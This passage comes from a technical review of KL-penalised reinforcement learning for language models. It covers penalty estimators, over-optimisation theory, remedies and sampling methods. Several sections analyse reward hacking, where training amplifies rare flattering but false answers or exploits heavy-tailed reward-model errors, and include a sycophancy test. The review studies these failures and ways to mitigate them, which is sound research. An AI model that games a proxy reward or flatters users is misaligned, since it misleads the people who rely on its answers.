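where the constant λ makes the probabilities add to one. With a right-or-wrong reward, A = 0.1 and T = 0.23, this solution is right 80% of the time instead of 90%. At T = 0.04 it is still wrong 3.6% of the time, whereas the tilted distribution is wrong about once in eight billion answers. However, it gives equally rewarded answers the same relative probabilities as the reference does, so as T falls to zero it has the same limit as the tilted distribution.

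Losses that treat each token separately add another error when responses have many tokens. They leave out the effect of early tokens on later penalties, which arises because each token changes which tokens can follow. Tang and Munos find that K3 used this way does not give the gradient of any divergence between whole responses.

Their experiments suggest that these errors matter when the model is far from its reference. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems at T = 0.001, and K3 in the loss reached about the same reward at a given divergence as a correct gradient did. The model stayed close to its reference, where swapping the arguments of the divergence makes little difference. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters, starting from a large divergence between the two. Training with K3 made little progress,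 while the correct gradients steadily reduced the divergence, fastest when they accounted for whole responses.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared K1 and K3, each placed in the reward or in the loss, on Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. With K3 in the reward, training collapsed at least partly at every coefficient tried. With K1 in the loss, it was often unstable. Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss, but K1 in the reward, the only one of the four with the right gradient, gave better models. At T = 0.05, its relative gains in accuracy over K3 in the loss were 6% on mathematics and 19% on university physics, chemistry and biology for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. That coefficient is fifty times the one in Tang and Munos's mathematics experiment, which may be why the choice mattered more here.

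Training is also harder to correct when the samples come from an older version of the model, as they often do in large systems. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reweights K3 by the ratio of the current model's probability to the older one's, and reports that the resulting unbiased gradient helped training converge. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also corrects GRPO's weighting, and reports accuracy on competition mathematics up to 6 percentage points higher than that of a leading recipe without a penalty. Its method also limits the weights and updates the reference model, so the gain can't be attributed to the correction alone.

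Another weakness of K3 is that the ratio ρ, an exponential of a difference in log-probabilities, can explode when the estimate covers a long response at once. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) therefore switches to K2 for its models, which fill in text in several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Training was stable with K2, while performance with K1 fluctuated and then fell to zero.

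### Whether to keep the penalty

Several developers have avoided these problems by removing the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source system for training models to reason at length, drops it on the grounds that such models move far from their starting point anyway. It uses rules to check answers and assign rewards, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. GLM-4.5 dropped the penalty too, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty or none can improve results in mathematics.

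DAPO's argument is about training in practice, because the ideal solution can stay close to the reference model. If the reference solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a model that always solves it needs a total divergence of only 6.9 nats, however long the response is. A model that has moved much further has changed in ways that the reward did not require. Those changes may still have been hard to avoid, because a neural network cannot always represent the reference distribution conditioned on a correct answer.

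At the coefficients developers commonly use, the penalty has almost no effect on the target distribution's success rate. *Bielik v3 Small* (2025), the report on a Polish language model, describes training on 12,000 mathematics problems with a penalty coefficient of 0.001. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, the target distribution multiplies the reference model's odds of being right by e¹⁰⁰⁰. Removing the penalty would leave the target's success rate at practically 100%, but the target would no longer favor the right answers that are more probable under the reference model. Removing it could also change the course of training.

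Shah and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.05 to 1 and found that smaller ones gave higher accuracy when the model trained on its own fresh samples. Part of this result follows from the target itself, since the ideal solution at T = 1 multiplies the odds of a right answer by only 2.7. The penalty was more useful when training used old samples. Without it, a 4-billion-parameter model became unstable while learning arithmetic puzzles from responses written up to 20 updates earlier. Either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilised training, at a coefficient of 0.005.

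*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that, without the penalty, GRPO collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end, and its error rose as training went on. These models were trained from scratch, so they had no original model to stay close to. The penalty, with a coefficient of 0.04, instead kept each update near the snapshot that had produced the latest samples.

Both results support limiting how far a model moves from the data it is learning from, but they don't show that it should stay near the model it was before reinforcement learning, as the tilted distribution requires. So for rewards that a program can check, the main reasons to keep a fixed reference are to preserve varied answers and earlier abilities. When the reward is a learned model of human preferences, the reference also limits how far training can exploit that model's mistakes, so dropping it is much riskier.

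### How many samples the penalty saves

Theorists have asked whether the penalty also reduces the amount of data a learner needs. Suppose a learner estimates rewards from samples and adopts the tilted distribution for those estimates. If the errors in the estimates have standard deviation s under the true target, the learner's divergence from the target is about s²/(2T²), so it loses about s²/(2T) on the penalised objective. Errors typically shrink as 1/√n after n samples, so the loss shrinks as 1/(Tn). Getting within ε of the optimum therefore takes on the order of 1/(Tε) samples, compared with 1/ε² in standard analyses without a penalty. With the penalty, cutting ε by a factor of ten takes ten times as many samples instead of a hundred times as many.

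Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) prove this rate for small ε in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. Their learner first samples from the reference, fits a reward function, and then samples from the resulting tilted distribution. The proof assumes that the reference has good coverage, meaning that a reward function that fits well on the reference's responses cannot be badly wrong elsewhere. They also prove that any algorithm needs, in general, at least the smaller of 1/(Tε) and 1/ε² samples, up to factors that depend on the number of possible reward functions. The penalty therefore reduces the number of samples needed only when ε is below T. At T = 0.001, for example, it does not help a learner that aims to come within 0.01 of the optimum.

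In 2025 Zhao and colleagues removed the coverage condition by adding a bonus to the estimated reward of responses the learner is unsure about. Their bound on the regret, which is the total loss over all rounds of learning, is proportional to 1/T and grows with log n, where n is the number of rounds. Earlier bounds grew with √n. Going from ten thousand rounds to a million multiplies √n by 10 but log n by only 1.5.

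Both papers measure error on the penalised objective, so a learner that matches the tilted distribution exactly has zero regret even if its true reward is well below the best possible. By the earlier bound, the tilted distribution's reward is at most T log(1/π0(y*)) below that of always giving the best response y*. Using that bound to guarantee a true reward within ε of the best requires T proportional to ε, which makes 1/(Tε) of order 1/ε² again. With right-or-wrong rewards, T does not have to be nearly as small as ε, because the target's error rate falls exponentially as T decreases.

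Zhao and colleagues suggest that their theory fits the observation that very large models improve after only tens of thousands of samples or a few thousand training steps. The theory may be part of the reason, but those models also start from a reference model that can already do much of the task. The proofs also assume that the learner can compute the tilted distribution exactly for any reward function it considers, so the results cover only the samples needed to learn the reward, not the difficulty of training a language model to match the target.

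## What happens when the reward is wrong

Training maximises a measured reward, called the proxy reward, while the designer cares about something else, the true value. Write the proxy as

r(x) = v(x) + δ(x),

where v is the true value and δ is the error. Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises r but lowers v. Developers use a KL penalty partly to prevent this, because a reward model is usually most reliable on answers like those it learned from. Whether the penalty works depends on how the error is related to the true value and on how often the error is extremely large.

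### Errors that only waste divergence

Suppose that, under the reference model, v and δ are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero. The true value has variance 1 and the error has variance s². The weight exp(r/T) is the product of exp(v/T) and exp(δ/T), so tilting acts on v and δ separately. Tilting a Gaussian of variance σ² raises its mean by σ²/T, leaves its variance unchanged and costs a KL divergence of σ²/(2T²). Adding the two parts gives:

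- a rise in the proxy reward of (1 + s²)/T
- a rise in the true value of 1/T
- a KL divergence of (1 + s²)/(2T²).

Lowering T keeps raising the true value, however large s is. With s² = 1 and T = 0.5, the proxy rises by 4 and the true value by 2, at a divergence of 4. A perfect reward would raise the true value by 2.83 at the same divergence. In general, a divergence of K raises the true value by √(2K/(1 + s²)).

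Even if the error δ isn't Gaussian, the tilted distribution of the true value v at a given T is exactly the one a perfect reward would produce, as long as δ is independent of v and exp(δ/T) has a finite average. The only harm from the error is added divergence.

### Errors that reverse the gain

When v and δ are dependent, the true value can fall. Since d log p(x)/dβ = r(x) − E[r], the true value changes at the rate

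dE[v]/dβ = Cov(v, r),

where the covariance is under the current tilted distribution, not the reference. With independent errors it equals the variance of v, which is never negative. With dependent errors it can start positive and become negative as the model moves.

Suppose 89.9% of the reference model's answers are ordinary, with a true value and proxy reward of 0. Another 10% are good, with a true value and proxy reward of 1. The remaining 0.1% are flattering but false, with a true value of −1 and a proxy reward of 2.

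| β = 1/T | Proxy reward | True value | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 0.27 | 2.66 |
| 5 | 1.56 | −0.19 | 4.17 |

The true value peaks at 0.49, near β = 2.85. The proxy is exactly right on 99.9% of the reference's answers, yet at β = 5 the trained model is worse than the reference. A KL penalty helps here only if the designer chooses a suitable T. Proxy reward and divergence both keep rising smoothly as β passes the peak, so the designer must take some measurements of true value to find it.

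### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential exp(−ct). Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t above 1. Then one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy could produce such answers 1% of the time and otherwise copy the reference. These answers have an average error of 1,500, so the proxy reward rises by about 15.

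| Threshold t | New probability of an error above t | Rise in proxy reward | KL from the reference | Largest possible rise in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

The last column assumes that the true value is Gaussian with variance 1, so a divergence of K can raise its mean by at most √(2K). Raising a rare event's probability from q to a larger but still small α requires a divergence of about α log(α/q). As t grows, α shrinks in proportion to 1/t while the logarithm grows only slowly, so the required divergence approaches zero. A policy can raise the proxy reward by any other amount, such as 1,500, in the same way.

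Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference and has a finite mean, there are policies that combine an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference. If the true value is light-tailed, its possible gain shrinks to zero along with the divergence. This holds whether or not error and true value are independent. The theorem assumes that actions have deterministic results and that only the final state earns reward, which fits a language model writing a single answer.

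In this case Z is infinite at every temperature and the penalised objective has no maximum. The theorem shows that useless policies with excellent scores exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow without limit, possibly along with the true value. They expect almost no gain in true value if a developer caps the divergence, though their argument for this is informal.

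They also prove that lowering T raises the true value without limit when the errors are independent and light-tailed and the true value is unbounded. This result needs a slightly stronger condition than the one they state, namely that the average of exp(δ/T) is finite at every temperature. If the error's tail falls as exp(−t), for example, Z is already infinite at T = 1.

The assumption that the error is independent of the true value v is hard to relax. In one of the paper's examples, v is a standard Gaussian, and the error has variance 4 when v is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every v, but very high proxy rewards come almost entirely from the middle group, where errors are large. The paper says the average true value among answers with extreme proxy rewards tends to 0, but the correct limit is 1, because within the middle group a higher v still makes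 an extreme proxy reward more likely. With either limit, the average true value levels off as the proxy reward rises.

Kwa and colleagues tested how heavy the tails are in two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's rewards looked roughly Gaussian on 16,000 answers written by a Llama model, but the evidence from random strings of tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The same divergence would be enough to keep only the top one in about 600,000 ordinary answers. These models therefore seem unlikely to have the heavy-tailed failure, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors, but those errors could still depend on the true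 value.

### Over-optimisation in experiments

The first careful measurements came from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies with reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

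The gold reward rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Where d is the square root of that divergence and a and b are fitted constants, the gold reward followed d(a − b log d) under reinforcement learning and d(a − bd) under best-of-n. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models, and more comparisons to train them on, gave higher gold rewards. A larger language model gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence as a smaller model's.

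An explicit KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward, and its effect resembled stopping training early. The theory explains part of this, because the tilted distribution has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its divergence. A penalty can therefore raise the proxy reward at a given divergence without raising the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that their finding may be sensitive to training settings.

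They also point out that independent Gaussian errors cannot explain the fall in gold reward. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, for instance, a proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which do not train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Penalising length changed the trade-off but did not stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

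Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ask in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* how much divergence a given amount of data can support. In their model, each response has an independent Gaussian true value with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K, no policy can gain more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

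The first limit is √(2K). The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of n Gaussian draws is only about σ√(2 log n) above average. A developer should therefore let K grow roughly as log(pM). More data raises the second limit slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 37%.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, measuring the peak gold reward as M grew. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M. Results were similar when they reweighted 8,192 sampled answers per prompt by exp(r/T), which approximates the tilted distribution directly. But log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better for that proxy when labels were noisy. The theory also explains a plateau better than a fall,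 because its ideal proxy is the expected true value given the comparisons, so a policy that raises this proxy reward raises the true value by the same amount on average.

### Tempering the reference and pooling models

One remedy is to adjust the temperature of the reference as well as the strength of the tilt. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, study the tempered-and-tilted distribution

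p(x) ∝ π0(x)^a exp(r(x)/T).

Setting a = 1 gives the ordinary tilted distribution, and a = 0 removes the reference. Setting a above 1 amounts to rewarding answers that were already probable, as with whole-answer sharpening.

If each kind of answer in the flattery example is a single text, setting a = 2 raises the best achievable true value from 0.49 to 0.79, because squaring the probabilities reduces that of the rare false answer by the largest factor. But if the good answers are a thousand texts with a probability of 0.0001 each, the true value never gets noticeably above zero. Tempering with a above 1 relies on overrated answers being individually less probable than good ones.

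Wang and colleagues choose a and T using questions with known answers. On multiple-choice science questions with images, their reference model was right 63.4% of the time, or 66.1% when it always gave its most probable answer. They paired it with artificial proxies of varying accuracy and set the weights on 200 questions. With an accurate proxy, the best a was close to zero. As the proxy got worse, performance fell gradually towards the reference model's. When the proxy did worse than chance, the method could make use of its errors by giving it a negative weight. These proxies erred at a set rate on questions with at most five options, so the test did not include rare answers with extreme errors.

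The same method can pool several models by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to its own power. On school mathematics problems, a small Gemma model averaged 43.7% alone and 60.1% when a pool of four models chose among its answers. Choosing by a single score or a simple sum of scores reached at most 59.4%. Most of the weight went to Phi-3.5, the strongest of the four, so a large part of the gain came from having a stronger model score the answers. When Phi-3.5 wrote the answers, the pool reached 83.9%, slightly below the 84.5% of the best simpler method.

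Pooling works best when the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model scores the right one of two answers higher by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. One model is right 84% of the time. Ten models with independent errors are right 99.9% of the time, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten are right only 91% of the time, and adding more cannot raise that above 92%. Reward models trained on similar data may well share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues state in the title of a 2023 paper, cited by Aouad and colleagues, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

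*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a more cautious approach and trains a policy against every proxy that is correlated enough with the true reward. This requires a believable lower limit on that correlation. In the flattery example, the correlation is positive under the reference and becomes negative only after training.

### Penalties that react to rare answers

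Another remedy replaces KL with a penalty that grows faster when a rare answer becomes common. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(q‖π0) = Σ q(x)²/π0(x) − 1.

With a penalty of λχ², the optimal distribution is proportional to π0(x) · max(r(x) − c, 0), where c is a threshold. Above c, weights grow linearly with reward, rather than exponentially as they do under a KL penalty. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error can rise by at most √χ² times the error's standard deviation under the reference, so the penalty controls heavy-tailed errors as long as their variance is finite. In the heavy-tailed example, χ² grows from about 100,000 to 100 million while KL shrinks from 0.15 to 0.0003.

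The chi-squared penalty also helps with the bounded errors of the flattery example. At the best λ, the true value reaches 0.96, about twice the best result with KL. Reducing λ to a tenth of its best value still gives 0.79, whereas reducing T to a tenth of its best value gives almost −1. However, if λ is small enough, the chi-squared optimum also consists entirely of false answers.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL at order 1 and log(1 + χ²) at order 2. They prove that limiting a divergence of order above 1 also limits the rise in proxy reward, provided the reward's tails fall at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. This condition excludes power laws such as 1/t³, although the chi-squared bound covers that case. Limiting the divergence prevents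 runaway proxy scores but does not guarantee any gain in true value. In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they made the tails artificially heavy by raising rewards to powers of up to 10. Higher-order penalties kept the proxy in closer agreement with a stronger reward model than KL did.

A designer can also clip the reward, which removes its tail. Kwa and colleagues warn that this creates a new error when the true value is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

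When the proxy is good, a more cautious penalty can give up some of the possible improvement. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compares the penalties by choosing among up to 1,024 sampled answers. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, exponential weights typically over-optimised as the number of samples grew, while linear weights avoided this but stopped improving early. The paper's own method adjusts the weights for each prompt, making them closer to linear when many answers score close to the maximum, and it reached higher peaks than linear weights alone. The paper calls this pattern of scores a heavy tail, though its rewards lie between 0 and 1. The method assumes that the distribution of scores indicates how far to trust them. But in the flattery example, swapping the true values of the good and the false answers would leave every score unchanged.

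*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalises the size of the training gradient instead of the distance from the reference. This steers the model towards weights where small changes hardly affect the reward, on the assumption that the proxy is more accurate there.

### Labelling the answers that training will favour

Developers can also correct the proxy with new human labels. If they label ordinary answers from the reference, they will rarely see the rare ones that training goes on to amplify. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose drawing the answers to label from a different distribution, the envelope. It takes the model that training on the uncorrected proxy would produce and gives extra weight to that model's less likely answers. They prove that the loss on the penalised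 objective is at most

(β/2) × C × (variance of the remaining error),

where the variance is over the labelled distribution and C is the largest factor by which any plausible trained model could exceed that distribution's probability for an answer. The envelope makes the worst-case C as small as possible.

In the simplest model, labelling an answer corrects the reward for that answer only. Suppose 100 bad answers, all overrated, together make up a thousandth of the reference's output. With strong enough optimisation, labelling about 1,500 answers sampled from the envelope is enough to find all 100 with 95% confidence. Even 70,000 labelled samples from the reference would very probably leave at least a dozen undetected, and training could then concentrate on those.

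The guarantee assumes that the true reward and the corrected proxy both lie within a known distance of the original proxy. Dandapanthula and colleagues concede that this is usually impossible to verify. In their experiments on writing clinical notes and on a controlled test of sycophancy, envelope labels reduced reward hacking, but labels on the original model's answers did not.

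## Methods that train or run a sampler for the target

The weight exp(−βG(x)) of one outcome is easy to compute, but for long texts nobody can calculate Z, the sum of all the weights. DPO avoids this sum by comparing two responses to the same prompt, so that Z cancels. Monte Carlo methods use the same cancellation to draw samples from the target for each answer, without changing the model's parameters. The alternative is to train a model to sample from the target directly. This takes more compute at the start, but each later answer takes only as much as ordinary text generation.

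### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Simulated annealing with β held fixed is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method: it keeps changing one outcome at random, and the share of time it spends at each outcome approaches the target probability. The general version, Metropolis–Hastings, also works when the proposals are not symmetric. A proposal distribution q(x′|x) suggests a new outcome x′ when the current one is x, and the algorithm moves to x′ with probability

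min{1, p(x′) q(x|x′) / (p(x) q(x′|x))},

and otherwise stays at x. The target p appears above and below the line, so Z cancels.

Once the chain follows p, it moves from x to x′ as often as from x′ to x, because both moves have probability min{p(x) q(x′|x), p(x′) q(x|x′)}. The distribution therefore stays at p. To converge to p from any starting point, the chain must also be able to reach every outcome and must not cycle through groups of outcomes in a fixed order.

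Suppose the target is the tilted distribution and the proposals are fresh answers from the reference model π0. The factors of π0 then cancel too, and the acceptance probability is min{1, exp((r(x′) − r(x))/T)}. Let a right answer earn a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with T = 0.2 and a reference model that is right 1% of the time. The chain always accepts a proposed right answer. When it holds a right answer, it accepts a proposed wrong one with probability e⁻⁵, about 0.7%. In the long run it holds a right answer 60% of the time, as the tilted distribution requires, but it needs about 100 proposals to find its first one. The theory guarantees that the chain converges to the target, but not how quickly.

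### Sampling from a sharpened model

Karan and Du use Metropolis–Hastings for whole-answer sharpening, where the target is proportional to π0(x)^β. Their algorithm, power sampling, picks a random position in the answer, has the model rewrite everything after it at a low sampling temperature, then accepts or rejects the rewrite. It builds the answer in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten proposals after each block, so that each stage starts from a reasonable draft.

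With β = 4, power sampling raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 competition mathematics problems from 49.6% to 74.8%. Lowering the sampling temperature alone gave 69.0%, so most of the gain was possible without the Markov chain. Training the model with GRPO on similar problems gave 78.5%. On programming problems, which the GRPO training did not cover, power sampling scored 57.3% and GRPO 53.7%. Power sampling generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

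Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, attribute much of this computation to the choice of where to start rewriting. Most tokens are nearly certain given the preceding text, so rewriting from them wastes computation. Their sampler concentrates its proposals where the model is uncertain.

A chain can also get stuck in a plausible but wrong line of reasoning because every small revision makes the answer less probable. In *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) run several chains at different values of β and let neighbouring chains swap answers. If the answer from the chain with the flatter target is more probable under π0, the chains always swap. Otherwise, they swap with a probability equal to the ratio of the smaller π0 probability to the larger, raised to the difference between the two values of β. Each chain keeps its own target,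 and the swaps need no further runs of the model.

The same paper identifies an error in the earlier implementation of power sampling, which never let a rewrite run longer than the answer it replaced. In the paper's example, a model writes at most two tokens, and each token has an even chance of ending the answer. At β = 2, two thirds of the answers should be one token long. The flawed sampler eventually produces only one-token answers, and half of those are unfinished.

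With the error fixed and four chains running, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 78.3% of 60 problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 73.3% for power sampling and 74.0% for GRPO. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the figures were 58.4%, 53.5% and 54.1%. A single corrected chain that generated as many tokens reached 75.3% and 54.9% on the two benchmarks, respectively. Swaps helped slightly in every comparison between equal numbers of chains with and without them. Without swaps, the model solved 76.7% of the AIME problems, one problem fewer, and 86.0% of the 500 competition problems, compared with 88.0% with swaps.

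### Sharpening compared with task rewards

Sharpening uses no information about which answers are right, so it can help only where the model already gives right answers higher probability than wrong ones. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) tested how much it can help. They trained models with the same reinforcement-learning procedure and changed only the reward, using log π0(x) for sharpening and correctness for the task. They also tried power sampling and beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial answers at each step.

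| Accuracy on the first try | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| Power sampling, β = 4 | 65.8% | 46.3% | 27.6% |
| Beam search | 69.2% | 44.8% | 30.0% |
| Trained on log π0, best checkpoint | 63.5% | 40.9% | 35.4% |
| Trained on log π0, last checkpoint | 19.6% | 1.9% | 12.0% |
| Trained on correctness, last checkpoint | 66.9% | 51.5% | 40.9% |

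Training on log π0 improved the models at first and then made them much worse, even though the reward kept rising. This happened because log π0 favors short answers, since every token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1. A ten-token guess with 90% probability per token has a probability of 0.35, while a 200-token derivation with 99% per token has 0.13. Sharpening at β = 4 makes the guess 46 times as likely as the derivation. When Mittal and colleagues trained on answers of fixed length, the Qwen2.5 model finished at 60.0% instead of 19.6%.

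They conclude that sharpening at the time of use works partly because limited computation keeps it from reaching its optimum. This explanation fits the answers from Karan and Du's sampler, which averaged 679 tokens, slightly more than the original model's 600.

But the comparison is probably unfair to power sampling. At β = 1 the sharpened target is the original model, so a correct sampler should match its accuracy. With Qwen2.5, the sampler in these experiments scored 47.7% on MATH-500 and 22.4% on AIME 2024, about ten and seven points below the original model. The one-way shortening of answers may be the reason. Raising β from 1 to 4 in this sampler did improve the AIME score, to 27.6%. The table is therefore weak evidence that sharpening fails on hard problems. The collapse during training does not depend on the sampler and is much better established.

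Combining a correctness reward with a sharpened reference added little. Qwen3-4B scored 45.3% on AIME 2024 after training with the correctness reward, a penalty coefficient of T = 0.0001 and an unsharpened reference. It scored 44.2% with a slightly sharpened reference.

### Sequential Monte Carlo and agents

Metropolis–Hastings revises one answer repeatedly. Sequential Monte Carlo instead runs N copies of the reference model side by side and moves effort from poor partial runs to promising ones. Write V(s) for the log of the average of exp(future reward/T) when the reference model continues from state s. If the reward comes only at the end, each step multiplies a copy's weight by

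exp(V(s_t) − V(s_{t−1})).

At chosen steps, the algorithm draws N runs with replacement, with probability proportional to their weights, then resets the weights to be equal. Some runs disappear and others continue as duplicates. Only relative weights matter, so Z cancels again. With a right-or-wrong reward and T = 0.2, a run with a 10% chance of success gets 6.4 times the weight of a run with a 1% chance. The weighted runs approach the tilted distribution as N grows. With a small N, the surviving runs may all share the same beginning.

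This method needs only samples from the model, not its probabilities, so it works with models available only through an API. Hwang and colleagues used it to steer agents built on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.1. They fine-tuned a smaller model on earlier runs to estimate V. For simplicity, they trained it to predict the average future reward, which differs from V when outcomes are uncertain. This makes the agent less likely to take risky actions than it would be under exact conditioning.

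With sequential Monte Carlo and 15 runs per task, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.67 on simulated science experiments, compared with 0.62 for taking the best of 15 independent runs. On a crafting game, it scored 0.85 against 0.73. With GPT-5.1, sequential Monte Carlo did worse on the crafting game, at 0.79 against 0.89, and Hwang and colleagues suspect that resampling discarded runs that would have succeeded. Both methods returned the run with the highest reward, so these experiments test sequential Monte Carlo as a search method but do not show whether its runs followed the tilted distribution.

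### Generative flow networks and trajectory balance

A generative flow network learns to build objects step by step so that it produces each finished object x with probability proportional to a positive number R(x). *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) develops the theory. The process is like an amount Z of fluid that enters at the start, splits at every choice, and reaches each object in the amount R(x). The amount that enters must equal the total that arrives, so Z is the sum of R(x) over all objects, which is the partition function.

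Early training losses compared the flow between neighbouring states, and news of a high reward took many updates to travel back to the first choices. *Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced a loss that covers the whole construction at once. It requires

Z × (probability of the steps taken) = R(x) × (probability of the same steps in reverse).

The last factor matters for molecules, which a model can assemble in several orders. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) notes that once the designer fixes the reverse probabilities, the loss has a single global minimum, at which the model samples the target. Text generated from left to right can be built in only one order, so the factor is 1.

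To aim at the tilted distribution, set R(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/T). Taking logarithms and squaring the difference between the two sides gives the trajectory balance loss:

[log Z + log(π(y)/π0(y)) − r(y)/T]².

The model π and the number log Z are both adjustable. If the loss is zero for every response, then π(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/T)/Z. Since the probabilities must add to one, Z must be the true partition function and π must be the tilted distribution.

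A low average loss on the learner's own samples does not show that the condition holds for every response. In the ten-option example, with a uniform reference and T = 1, a learner might pick each bad option only once in a million tries. If log Z is set to −2.30 instead of the correct −1.51, the loss averages about 0.001 over the learner's own samples, even though the target gives bad options 55% of the probability. But the loss averages 126 over evenly drawn options. Trajectory balance can train on samples from any source, and samples from outside the model expose such gaps.

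On the model's own fresh samples, the method is closer to ordinary training than its name suggests. The average gradient of the loss is

2E_π[(log Z + log(π/π0) − r/T) ∇log π].

The average of ∇log π is zero, so the log Z term drops out, leaving twice the gradient of the reverse divergence from the tilted distribution, or −2/T times the gradient of the penalised reward. A wrong Z makes the updates noisier without changing their average. For example, if a model and its reference both choose evenly between a right and a wrong answer, T = 1, and log Z has its correct value of 0.62, the two answers contribute gradients of −0.38 and −0.62 with respect to the log-odds of the right one. With log Z = 10, they contribute 9 and −10. The average is −0.5 in both cases.

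### FlowRL and GFlowRL

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies trajectory balance to long mathematical reasoning. A small network estimates log Z from the prompt. Summing log-probabilities over thousands of tokens made gradients explode, so the method divides log(π/π0) by the length of the response. It also reweights samples from older versions of the model, with limits on the weights, and normalises rewards within each group as GRPO does. Without the reweighting, average accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 35.6% to 26.7%.

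Across six mathematics benchmarks, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% with FlowRL, 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO. FlowRL's advantage was smaller at 7 billion parameters and did not hold on every benchmark. On AMC 2023, the smaller model scored 54.5% with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to matching a distribution instead of maximising reward. This contrast is hard to defend because they also prove the gradient equivalence described above. Penalised reward maximisation has the same target, so the real differences must be in the temperature, the length normalisation and the handling of old samples.

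Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, tested whether the network for log Z helped. When they replaced its output with random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, average accuracy was 36.19%, compared with 35.61% for the learned network. The network starts from random weights and has only a few hundred updates to learn, so its estimates may never have become accurate. The gradient formula suggests that more accurate estimates of log Z would not have mattered much. However, the network made training unstable. In FlowRL's training log, 55 of 421 steps had gradient norms above a million, while GRPO's norms averaged 0.24.

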